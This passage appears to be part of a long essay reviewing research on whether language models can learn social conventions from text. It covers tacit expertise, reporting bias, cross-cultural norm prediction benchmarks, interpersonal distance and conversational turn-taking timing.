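An experiment on tutoring suggests that a model can sometimes describe a practice better than its practitioners can. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 700 online maths lessons with young children. Each excerpt from these lessons ended with a child's mistake, followed by the reply a novice tutor gave and the reply an expert would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues instead showed GPT-4o pairs of novice and expert replies and had it write its own guide.

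They then gave one guide or the other to people who had never tutored maths and asked them to respond to new mistakes. Those with the model's guide came closer to the experts' scores than those with the experts' own guide. Much of the advantage lay in how the tutor worded things for the child, which the experts had apparently found harder to explain than to do. The scores call for some caution because GPT-4o assigned them, though experienced tutors also rated a sample of the replies. Tutoring is more a skill than a convention, but the experiment separates what experts fail to state from what can be inferred from their words.

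*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies people's tastes to look for knowledge that nobody could put into words. It uses 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements of them from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism, fiction and humour. The judgements come from ordinary activity, such as an editor accepting a story, a jury awarding a prize or readers voting for a joke. The team used this data to create 42 prediction tasks, such as picking out the academic papers that others would cite most.

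For each task, Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors. The first used only programs that check something definite, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The second added criteria written in plain language, such as whether a paper compares its results with suitable alternatives, and a language model scored each text against them. The third was a language model trained on the texts and their verdicts, which could use any pattern it found. If the third did better than the second, the judgements depended on something the written criteria had missed. The researchers call this difference in performance the articulability gap.

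A sceptic could reply that they simply hadn't thought of the right criteria. They used four automated methods to search for more, and then estimated the value of those still missing with capture-recapture, a technique that ecologists use to count animals they have not caught. If nearly every fish in today's net carries a tag from an earlier catch, few untagged fish are left in the lake. In the same way, if a new round of searching mostly turns up criteria already on the list, few remain to be found. Let *G* be the improvement in prediction from the latest round and *μ* the share of its proposals that were new. The missing criteria should then be worth at most

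*G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*),

plus an allowance for rare ones of unusual value. If the latest round added one percentage point and a fifth of its proposals were new, the missing criteria would add at most a quarter of a point before the allowance.

The gap appeared in every field. According to Spangher and colleagues, people's preferences are at least 85% articulable in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The existence of a gap seems better supported than any estimate of its size. Spangher and colleagues put humour in the less articulable group, yet they also call it "highly articulable" and remark that jokes can be explained in words after all. The gaps for single tasks also reach 26% in mathematics and 28% in software, which is hard to reconcile with 85% unless that figure is some kind of average.

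It tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgement, with a correlation of 0.46. This fits Collins's idea that some knowledge belongs to groups. But Spangher and colleagues say they do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge in his sense or Polanyi's, only to have ruled out several other explanations. They also studied preferences, and a magazine's taste in stories need not be arbitrary in the way that keeping left is, nor do its readers have to match one another's choices.

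Even so, the result weakens the argument that a machine cannot learn from people what they cannot put into words. The trained model was small by current standards, with eight billion weights, but it still picked up regularities that a long search for criteria had missed. For conventions of this kind, acting correctly may even be easier for a model than describing the rule, as it is for people. An agent could then fail a test that asks it to describe the conventions but pass the stricter test of behaving acceptably on first encounter.

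However, Cho and colleagues gave their model a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and Spangher and colleagues gave theirs a verdict on every text. A corpus often lacks such comparisons and verdicts. Pretraining data includes some, for instance from websites where users vote on answers, but nobody records a score after a greeting or a pause in a meeting.

### The talk of closed groups

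Collins and Thorne argue that the people who know most about a subject never write down some of what they know. Their main example comes from a study published in 2014, in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational wave physicists a radical critique of the standard detectors. A physics professor had written the paper, and one respondent called it "professionally done", but the physicists still recognised it as fringe science and decided not to follow it up.

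Their reasons included never having heard of the journal or the author, the author's thin record, and a journal whose contributors mostly cited one another. The style also seemed wrong to them, and the paper looked like another attack on relativity, a kind of paper they considered outdated. Collins added that years of training had directed their attention elsewhere. He and Thorne hold that physicists pick up nearly all of this in conversation within small groups of trusted colleagues. Language models do not take part in those conversations, and they cannot simply rely on what is published, since most published papers have hardly any readers.

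Physicists' choice of journals is at least partly a convention. They want to publish where their colleagues read and to read where their colleagues publish, and a different set of journals could have served them equally well.

But most of the reasons on the list do appear in writing. A field's papers will not cite a journal that nobody in the field has heard of, and reference lists show when a circle of authors cite one another. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might "stumble on similar demarcation criteria" from written sources alone. But they argue that physicists would not accept a statistical measure in place of a feel for what is relevant, because such a measure would rule out every new idea. Experts do consider a strange idea when it comes from somebody they respect, as they did when Joe Weber claimed that his type of detector was vastly more sensitive than anyone had thought.

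This reply is effective against a learner that only counts mentions. A better learner could consider who proposed an idea and how colleagues had treated that person before, and it could draw on the published history of the Weber affair. The obvious experiment would be to train a model without the list of reasons, then give it the fringe paper and ask whether a busy physicist should read it.

The objection is stronger for conventions that affect only a group's conversation. Suppose that "that's interesting" means "I think you're wrong" in one laboratory and is a compliment in another. Both laboratories might write identical papers. If no member ever describes, records or complains about the meetings, the corpus will not show which laboratory uses which meaning.

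Collins and Thorne don't regard this as a permanent barrier. They can imagine putting a model that handles speech into such a group and letting it learn from the group's conversations, though they think it would also need a structured upbringing. Even after decades with these physicists, Collins lacks the general physics training they had before joining the specialty.

### Writers mention the exception

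People also write about public behavior unevenly. In 2013 the computational linguists Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme gave the name "reporting bias" to the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Writers leave out what their readers will take for granted, such as the fact that commuters in a particular underpass all keep left.

Suppose a million people walk through the underpass, 999,000 keeping left and 1,000 keeping right. If one walker in a million writes about somebody keeping left, and one in a thousand of those who keep right causes a collision that somebody posts about, the corpus will contain about one mention of each. A learner that estimated the share of walkers on each side from the share of mentions would conclude that the passengers have no convention.

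A better learner would consider why the writer chose to mention something. People seldom complain that a stranger walked where everybody walks, so a complaint about a man walking on the right is good evidence that others keep left. Reporting bias hides ordinary behavior, but it also makes each report of a breach more informative. Superior inference would help here, because the agent has to reason about the writer as well as what the writer describes.

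How much a breach of a convention reveals depends on the number of alternatives. If people must keep either left or right, and both were equally likely beforehand, a story about a tourist who got glared at for keeping right shows that the rule is to keep left, which is one bit of information. If a village could have any of ten equally likely greetings, a story about one that was badly received rules out only that greeting, which is about 0.15 of a bit. This evidence also depends on someone breaking the convention. Newcomers, children and foreigners commit most breaches, so memoirs and travel writing probably contain more of this evidence than locals' accounts of their own lives. If no outsider ever joins a group, its members may follow a rule so consistently that no one has occasion to mention it.

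Reports of breaches are a less reliable guide to what happens after the breach. If a man jumps a queue and starts a shouting match, several people may write about it, but probably nobody will if everyone sighs and lets him in. A reader of such stories would learn that queue-jumping is wrong, but would overestimate how often people do anything about it.

Current models show an error of this sort. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how observers would and should react to norm-breaking, using 450 descriptions originally from Reddit, such as one of a man wearing his friend's underwear. The answers depended heavily on how close the observer was to the offender. "Do nothing" made up 22% of the responses for family and close friends, 38% for colleagues and acquaintances, and 60% for strangers. Direct confrontation fell from 35% to 12.5% to 8% across the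 same groups.

All six models in the study predicted too much punishment, especially gossip, which the open models overestimated by up to 66% for colleagues and acquaintances. When asked what observers *should* do, the models switched from gossip to telling the offender off, while people still preferred restraint. The commercial models did shift towards inaction when the observer was a stranger, so they had learned part of the pattern.

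Reporting bias would produce this error, but the later training that teaches chatbots to give responsible advice might also produce it. The human answers are also expectations, and nobody watched what observers did. Most scenarios involved behaviour the raters thought morally wrong, so the study is about norms and only indirectly about conventions.

The error would matter to an agent trying to learn a convention from people's reactions. Suppose the agent greets a stranger in an unfamiliar town and thinks there is an even chance that the greeting was wrong. The stranger doesn't react. If the agent believes that 90% of mistakes draw a reaction and that correct greetings draw none, it will estimate about a 9% chance that it made a mistake. If strangers in fact don't react to 60% of mistakes, the chance is 37.5%. The agent would mistake people's politeness for approval and continue to offend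 them.

Uneven reporting may affect some subjects more than others. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), which used a survey of 90 societies, found that models distinguished societies better by their norms about kissing and flirting than by their norms about talking or reading a newspaper. This may be because people write more openly about what they find vulgar.

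### Predicting 555 everyday judgements

Even so, models know more than a little about ordinary, unremarkable behaviour, at least in the United States. The experiment that shows this is the best evidence for the pretraining claim. It used 555 everyday scenarios, such as reading in church or drinking water at a job interview. A group of 555 Americans (the matching number is a coincidence) had each rated how appropriate some of the scenarios were, on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating for every scenario, and compared its error with the distance between each person's own ratings and the average.

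When allowed to answer in fractions, GPT-4.5 was off by 0.68 points on average, closer than any of the 555 people. With whole-number answers, it beat 99.6% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7%, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96%. Hardly anyone writes down whether it is acceptable to mumble at the cinema. Psychologists have published similar ratings since the 1970s, and the models may have been trained on some of them, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result. It seems much more likely that the models learned to estimate what Americans think from a great many passing remarks and scenes in stories.

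The comparison favors the models, however, because they predicted the average rating, while the people gave their own opinions. Suppose half of the raters give a scenario 9 and the other half give it 3. A model that predicts the average, 6, makes no error. Every person is three points off, though each of them may know how opinion divides.

*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* reports a fairer test on the same 555 scenarios, in which 320 people had the same task as the models: to estimate what Americans in general think. Six models still clearly beat the average person. Many people gave extreme answers, as if every act were simply right or wrong, even though they were estimating a population average. So some of the models' lead probably comes from skill at estimating averages. Someone who rates an act 0 when the true average is 2 has made a large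 numerical error but still knows not to do it.

The same experiment also indicates that people have knowledge the models lack. Individuals made different mistakes, so averaging their estimates cancelled many of them out. The models tended to share mistakes, so averaging their estimates helped very little. Combining people's estimates with the models' worked better than using either alone, which could not happen if the models' estimates already contained all the information in people's.

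GPT-4.5's worst error was about waving to a friend in one's own room, which it put at 3.02 and people had rated 7.72. The three later models all came within about 1.2 points of the human rating. The evidence was probably already available to GPT-4.5, which made poor use of it, since people are unlikely to have written much about waving indoors between the release of GPT-4.5 and the later models.

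Other errors persisted. All four models rated kissing at the cinema much more acceptable than people did, predicting between 6.11 and 7.53 against a rating of 4.57. The researchers suggest that films and novels are full of such kisses and seldom describe how they affect the person in the next seat. If so, the text misrepresents the convention, and an agent that understood why novelists put couples in cinemas could correct for some of the distortion. The models also rated mumbling at the cinema below 2, while people gave it 4. People may have thought of mumbling as the considerate way to talk during a film, which a good reasoner could work out from what cinemas are for.

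As in most tests of everyday norms, few of the scenarios depend on an arbitrary convention, so a model could score well without knowing, for example, what silence means in a given committee. The scenarios also name the act and the place, and the word "mumble" already suggests a fault, which may have misled the models. An agent sitting in the cinema would hear only a low voice two rows ahead and would have to decide for itself whether the speaker was being rude or considerate.

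## Conventions that differ between societies and communities

Patients stand in line in some clinics, while in others a newcomer asks who arrived last, remembers that person's face and sits in any free chair. Either system keeps people in order as long as everyone uses the same one. Novels and travel writing describe both, so both have left traces in the corpus. But an arriving patient needs to know which system that clinic uses. Local conventions therefore mainly challenge the claim's second premise, that the traces show which convention holds in which setting.

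Suppose a region has 200 clinics, and the agent knows that 20% of them use the asking system. It then reads a complaint about a waiting room where nobody could see who was next. Such a complaint is ten times as likely to come from a clinic that uses asking as from one with a line. If the complaint names the clinic, the probability that it uses asking rises from 20% to about 71%. If the complaint names only the region and could equally be about any of the 200 clinics, the probability for each clinic rises to about 20.3%.

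The agent may be able to work out more than the writer meant to reveal. A reader who knew every bus route in the country might identify the clinic from a complaint that mentions a steep hill and the number 14 bus. A superintelligent agent would probably be very good at this, but it would still depend on the writer including such details.

People also write far more about some places than others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes training data as following a steep power law, under which most pieces of knowledge appear only rarely. A model that has read little about a small town has to guess from what it knows of the country or of better-documented towns nearby. The guess is usually good, but it fails wherever the town differs from its neighbours, which is where a visitor most needs the information.

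### Facts that few documents mention

Early evidence suggested that language models learn rare facts poorly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the sampled questions that had previously had many documents, so having more relevant documents probably caused the higher accuracy.

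"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ weights, over five million times as many as BLOOM, to match the accuracy on rare facts of people who could read the background text. Adding more web text also looked unpromising, because subjects that were rare in one large collection tended to be rare in the others.

The estimate is out of date. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving the model the passage leading up to that fact and asking for the missing piece. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply it for 95–98% of the facts. The paper then tested recall with plain questions in both directions, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.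 Without reasoning first, these models could not recall 25–33% of the facts. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not produce directly.

Obscure facts were only slightly less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 percentage points. This supports the pretraining claim, since much apparent ignorance may be a difficulty with retrieval that a better reasoner could overcome. However, Wikipedia states its facts outright, in articles that name their subject, and developers probably prioritize it in training, while a clinic's waiting-room system rarely has any of these advantages.

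### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues tested local knowledge much more directly. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party. The researchers named a society and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict its average rating for each scenario.

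A good reasoner could work out many of these norms from their purpose, but purposes that all societies share cannot explain why societies differ. The differences are therefore closer to conventions than the ratings themselves are, although some may not be arbitrary because they come from religion, crowding or climate.

A model can score well within every society without capturing any of the differences between them. The example below has three invented societies and a model that gives each scenario the same rating in all three.

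| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Model's estimate for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Talking at a party** | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| **Eating on a bus** | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Singing in a library** | −1.9 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.5 |

The model's estimates are the averages of the three societies' ratings. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The estimates correlate with people's ratings at 0.97 in society A, almost exactly 1 in B and 0.96 in C, because all three societies rate talking at parties above singing in libraries. Yet the model would give a visitor the same advice about eating on the bus in A, where people accept it, and in C, where they mind.

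The real models did slightly better than this. In the table below, the within-society column gives the average correlation across the 150 scenarios in one society. The between-society column gives the average correlation across societies for one scenario, so it is high only if the model's estimates tend to be higher for societies that find the behaviour more acceptable. The last column compares the spread of the model's estimates across societies with the spread in the survey.

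| | Within-society correlation | Between-society correlation | Estimated differences as a share of measured ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

Random error in the survey explains little of the shortfall, since correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' repeated answers raised the between-society correlations only to 0.26–0.40. Within a society, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did, so the models were not simply avoiding extreme numbers.

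A forecaster who knows little should predict small differences, so GPT-5's underestimates of the differences between societies are less of a fault than they seem. Squared error is lowest when the spread of the estimates is *r* times the true spread, where *r* is the correlation between the estimates and the truth. GPT-5's correlation was 0.27, so the best spread for its estimates would have been about 27% of the true spread. The actual spread was 49%, so GPT-5 still distinguished between societies more strongly than its knowledge justified.

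By a rough calculation, the models' estimates of how societies differ were little or no better than assigning every society the world average. Let *s* be the spread of the estimates as a share of the true spread, and treat the averages in the table as if they described one typical scenario. The squared error in the differences, relative to that of a model that gives every society the world average, is then 1 + *s*² − 2*rs*. This is 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6, so Gemini's estimates removed about 9% of the error and Claude's removed none. Scaling the estimates up to the true spread would have increased the error.

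### Where the models did better and worse

The models knew more about some behaviours than the averages show. GPT-5's between-society correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models ranked the behaviours in nearly the same order. They did best on behaviours that people considered vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed on each scenario.

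Accuracy also varied greatly by society. Leading models had beaten nearly everyone in the American test, but in the 90-society test GPT-5.4 was closer to the local average than 92% of respondents in its best society and only 2% in its worst. Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate by this measure, ranged from 99% to 17%. As in the American test, the comparison favors the models.

Having a lot of writing about a country does not guarantee that a model can predict what is distinctive about it. The models made smaller errors in richer countries, which tend to be better documented, but most of this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how typical each society's ratings were and how widely they varied between scenarios. The models also captured more of Asian societies' departures from the world average than of Western societies'. For each point of departure, Gemini's estimate moved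 by an average of 0.44 points for Asian societies and 0.29 for Western ones.

When the researchers named no society, three models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. But these default ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers. Among the 90 surveyed societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model. An agent that did not know where it was might therefore follow a somewhat inaccurate picture of American conventions.

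Asking in the local language helped somewhat. In 16 societies, it raised the between-society correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in the size of the differences. But larger differences were not always more accurate. The researchers also asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of those countries' languages. Using each country's own language produced more variation than English prompts did, and this extra variation matched the real differences better in two models but not in the other two.

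Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, which makes the comparison between the two countries particularly clean. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers. For each point of real difference, the estimated difference changed by −0.02 to 0.10 points when the prompt was in English and by −0.19 to 0.06 points when it was in Arabic. Arabic narrows down the region, but it cannot show which of the two countries the agent is in.

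The survey's samples may not represent their societies well. Local researchers recruited people they could easily reach, and on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. On three questions about values, however, the survey's national averages correlated with those from representative surveys at 0.73 to 0.85. Where comparison was possible, students and the full sample gave almost identical results, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its predictions. A skewed sample therefore probably doesn't explain the main result. All four models tested have successors, which might do better. The study did not test these newer models, although the researchers used some of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, to help prepare the paper.

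### Missing knowledge or poor elicitation

Eriksson and colleagues say they cannot tell why the models did badly. The models may have little information about particular societies, the prompts may fail to bring out what they have, or the models may be bad at turning it into numbers. If the corpus holds no trace of how Algerians and Saudis differ, superintelligence would not help. If it holds a trace that current training doesn't extract, a better learner would do better. If a model has already learned the difference but can't express it when prompted, more careful reasoning might be enough.

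The gains from local languages suggest that English prompts failed to elicit some of what the models knew, as do the results on Wikipedia facts. But reasoning before answering did not clearly help here. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned briefly before each answer, had between-society correlations of 0.32 and 0.40 after correction for noise. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which ran without reasoning, had correlations of 0.33 and 0.26. The models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show whether reasoning helps.

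All four models struggled with the same behaviours, which suggests a shared cause, probably the writing they have in common. Even so, Gemini's 0.40 shows that current methods can already recover more than some models do. A direct test would be to give a model a large collection of Algerian and Saudi novels, newspapers and forum posts and ask it again. Kandpal and colleagues did something similar with trivia, and models given the right passage no longer struggled with rare facts. If the collection improved the estimates, the differences must have left traces in the writing; otherwise, the evidence might be absent or still too faint for the model to use.

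### Other tests of cultural knowledge

*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points to the same problem of placing a rule, and it includes Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model than any in the 90-society test. The benchmark contains 2,348 norms specific to particular communities in 49 countries and 975 that it classes as universal. In one task, 21 models were asked whether a norm was specifically tied to a given country. Every model wrongly answered yes more often for a country in the same region as the correct one than for a distant country, by 1.2 to 6.4 percentage points. The models seem better at identifying the region a norm comes from than the country.

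In another task, the models had to assess plausible statements that attributed a norm to the wrong country in the right region. They accepted the mistake or added one of their own in 41% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Some of the answers counted as failures may have been correct, because neighbouring countries often share norms. For example, Liang and colleagues treat the rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice as Chinese, but people in Japan also avoid doing this, because of a similar link with funerals, so a model could lose marks for correctly accepting the rule as Japanese. GPT-5.5 also wrote all the statements and graded the answers, although using judges from other companies left the ranking of the models almost unchanged.

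*The Culture Within* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt names a country, such as Indonesia, and then states a norm that contradicts what the model knows about it. Models sometimes abandoned answers they had got right when the prompt named only the country. This is a weakness if the stated norm is false. But if a resident of a particular town tells the agent that people there do things differently from the rest of the country, the agent should believe the resident. It therefore needs to judge how reliable its informant is and how much conventions vary within the country.

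*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports that adding the country's name improved the results of a small model, LLaMA-3-8b, but lowered GPT-5's. The suggested explanation, which is a conjecture, is that GPT-5's later training pushes it towards Western defaults. *Cultural Compass* (2026) points out that benchmarks do not separate norms that apply between people from those that apply between people and AI systems. An agent might know how guests greet their hosts in a given village without knowing how the hosts expect a robot to greet them.

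### Towns, trades and online communities

Conventions can differ between towns in the same country, so naming the country identifies a setting only roughly. Lewis's rule about dropped phone calls belonged to one town in Ohio, and it entered the philosophical literature because he grew up there. The next town may have had the opposite rule but no philosopher to write about it. Smaller settings are more numerous, and less is written about each one. A national average may be right about most towns, but it doesn't show which ones are exceptions.

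A trade's conventions are often better documented than a town's, because trades write manuals and textbooks to train newcomers. Trade conventions can also cross borders. Cooks in many kitchens shout a warning when they pass behind someone with a hot pan, though the word varies. But people belong to several groups at once. A nurse at a union meeting might follow the union's conventions about who speaks first, then return to the ward and follow the hospital's. An agent that knew only which building she was in could not tell which conventions she was following.

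Open online communities are the most favourable case for the pretraining claim. Their members act by writing, so a corpus that includes a forum contains the behaviour itself as well as descriptions of it, often labelled with the forum's name. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) compares a corporate technical support forum with a comedy forum. The moderators of each rely partly on written rules and partly on their knowledge of how people have interacted there and how earlier disruptions ended. A model could learn much of this from the archive, but if moderators delete the worst posts, the archive will not show what they were responding to. Private groups may be missing from the corpus entirely.

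### Is anything appropriate everywhere?

Leibo and colleagues treat such cases as normal in social life. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, which is a looser definition than one based on coordination problems. A convention's scope can be as narrow as one family or as wide as a population of strangers. What counts as appropriate therefore always depends on the group and the context.

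A shorter essay, *Societal and technological progress*, uses this argument to dispute a common assumption in AI safety, that people with enough information and time to reflect would converge on the same values. It argues that disagreements often persist despite education, information and time, and that societies hold together because conventions, norms and institutions let people live with their disagreements. It borrows the philosopher Richard Rorty's image of a patchwork quilt, in which each community is a patch with its own rules. On this view, an AI system that behaves badly has usually broken the rules of a particular community.

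The essay also argues that people cannot easily tell which of their own rules outsiders share. It distinguishes "thin" principles, such as preventing harm, from the "thick," locally detailed moral codes of particular cultures. People punish breaches of both in the same way, which makes it hard for members of a culture to tell the two apart. If that is right, they will often write down a local rule as though it applied everywhere, and a learner would find the rule in the corpus without any indication of its limits.

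Leibo and colleagues credit language models with general knowledge, such as that a stray sweet wrapper is less likely than a stray phone to belong to somebody. In their view, current systems often fail because they lack information about the situation, which they call "a data problem just as much as a reasoning or intelligence problem". A chatbot may be unable to tell whether its user is in a quiet library or a busy casino, so its designers choose bland behaviour that will offend nobody in either place.

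Several readers defended common principles in comments on the essay. One suggested that what makes people happy in hindsight may be fairly universal. Another said that some acts are atrocities regardless of culture, and that people should oppose communities that consider such acts essential to their culture, not compromise with them. Liang and colleagues take a similar position in their benchmark. They draw some of their universal norms from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and count it as an error when a model treats the ban on torture as a local custom, though they acknowledge that some philosophical and legal traditions would dispute this.

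Leibo and colleagues accept that war crimes are widely condemned, but they regard this condemnation as a principle that particular political systems defend for practical reasons, not as a timeless truth. They add that anyone who tries to say which values people share does so from within some culture.

This dispute is mostly about what makes a principle binding, and an agent doesn't need to resolve it to know that most people condemn torture. Leibo and colleagues are clearly right about conventions in the narrow sense, since reflection alone would never lead Japanese and French drivers to choose the same side of the road. Common principles are still useful to an agent that doesn't know the local convention. If it knows that mourners nearly everywhere want visitors to show respect, it can guess that the colour of its clothes may matter and ask before the funeral.

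An agent that mistakes a local rule for a universal one has no reason to check whether other communities follow it, and current models distinguish the two inconsistently. When Liang and colleagues asked models to classify norms as universal or specific to a culture, GPT-4.1 classed 70% of the universal norms as specific, while no model made the opposite mistake more than 8% of the time. When they asked about one country at a time, the models mostly treated specific norms as more widespread than they were, and the worst model extended about a third of them to countries not included in the benchmark's answer.

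## Conventions of gesture, distance and timing

A visitor who knows which town she is in and what its customs are still has to carry them out with her own body. She has to stop at the right distance from her host, look at him for the right length of time, and start talking when he finishes. If she meets someone in a narrow corridor, one of them has to step aside while there is still room.

An agent could fail to follow a bodily convention because it doesn't know the convention exists, doesn't know its value (in centimetres or milliseconds, for example), or lacks the skill to perceive and move in time. Writers often mention that such a convention exists and sometimes give its value. Skill is harder to get from text, and it bears on the claim's fourth premise, that the agent can put what it has extracted into practice.

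A reader can learn a convention of gaze without learning how long a look should last. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reviews research on gaze in conversation. Listeners look at the speaker for long stretches, while the speaker alternates between looking at the listener and looking away. One proposed rule is that the speaker should glance at the listener at some point and expect to find the listener looking. An agent that knew this rule would still not know whether to hold the look for one second or three.

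### How close to stand

If one person in a conversation prefers to stand 90 cm away and the other prefers 130 cm, at least one of them has to accept a different distance. In 1966 the anthropologist Edward Hall described four zones: up to about 46 cm for intimates, 46 to 122 cm for friends, 122 to 210 cm for more formal dealings, and anything farther for public occasions. He also proposed that people stand closer together in southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab world than in northern Europe, North America and Asia.

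Much of the support for Hall's theory was anecdotal, so *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski et al., 2017) surveyed 8,943 people in 42 countries. Participants looked at a drawing of two figures on a scale from 0 to 220 cm, imagined being one of them, and marked how close the other could come before a conversation felt uncomfortable. The average was 135.1 cm for a stranger, 91.7 cm for an acquaintance and 31.9 cm for someone close.

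The distance people kept from strangers correlated only weakly (0.38) with the distance they kept from intimates. According to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017), Romanians wanted the most space from strangers but were among those who stood closest to people they knew well. For each degree warmer a place was, people preferred strangers about 0.8 cm closer and intimates about 1.3 cm farther away. An agent that had learned only that people in cold countries "keep their distance" would wrongly expect them to stand farther from their families too.

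A text-trained model can learn approximate values for 42 countries from this study. But participants marked these distances on a drawing, and Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour may differ. The Romanian figures come from only 56 people. The averages also don't show how close to stand in a crowded lift or beside a hospital bed. For bodily conventions that nobody has measured, the agent has to rely on less direct evidence, such as a novel in which a man backs away as his guest leans in, which shows that the guest is too close but not by how much.

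### When to start speaking

In a 2009 study, Tanya Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in filmed natural conversations in ten languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that the gap between question and answer averaged 208 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second. The average ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish.

Other studies give different values. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average gap between speakers of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 750 milliseconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia. That average comes from 62 exchanges, and the methods differed from those of Stivers and colleagues, but it suggests that their ten languages did not cover the full range of average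 gaps.

People read meaning into these fractions of a second. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome responses, such as refusals. In one of their examples, a caller asks whether somebody will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers his own question with "Probably not." If a gap of 750 milliseconds really is ordinary in Garrwa, a listener used to English might mistake a willing yes for a reluctant one.

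Most written dialogue leaves out the gaps between speakers. Linguists who study recorded talk do mark pauses in their transcripts, so the corpus contains some exact timings, but an agent that has read them must still time its own replies. People need at least 600 milliseconds to prepare one word, about three times the usual gap, so they must start planning a reply while the other person is still talking. Levinson and Torreira estimate that a listener who waited for silence and then chose between two prepared replies would start about 550 milliseconds after the speaker stopped, but 70% to 82% of replies start within 500 milliseconds.

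A superintelligent agent could presumably prepare its words much faster than that, but it couldn't just wait for silence before replying. Consonants such as *p* and *t* contain silences of up to 180 milliseconds, so a pause shorter than that may be only part of a word. To reply on time, the agent has to use the sentence and the speaker's intonation to predict when the speaker will finish. In one recorded story, a woman says that Vera was talking on the phone to her mom. The sentence could have ended at "talking" or at "phone", and her intonation helps to show that it hadn't. Ordinary text contains almost no information about intonation.

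Some of the timing, however, is not arbitrary. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* notes that users of sign languages, like speakers, most often reply after about 200 milliseconds, although they communicate through a different channel. An agent that aimed for this delay everywhere would probably be tolerable in most places and slightly odd in a few.

### The embodiment objection

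A more radical objection is that concepts depend on bodily experience. On this view, an agent without a body could memorise every distance reported in the literature and still not understand what "too close" means. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* traces this idea to Aristotle, who thought that nobody could think without mental images.

People who have been blind from birth are the best evidence that language can teach a great deal about the visible world. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately. It also describes a 2019 study by Kim, Elli and Bedny, in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows.

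But only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows, and blind participants who knew the colours of fruits did not use colour when sorting the fruits into groups. Other studies find the same loss of fine detail. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, blind and sighted people's similarity judgments differed more for pairs of birds, such as a crow and a dove, than for pairs of places, such as a swamp and a bay.

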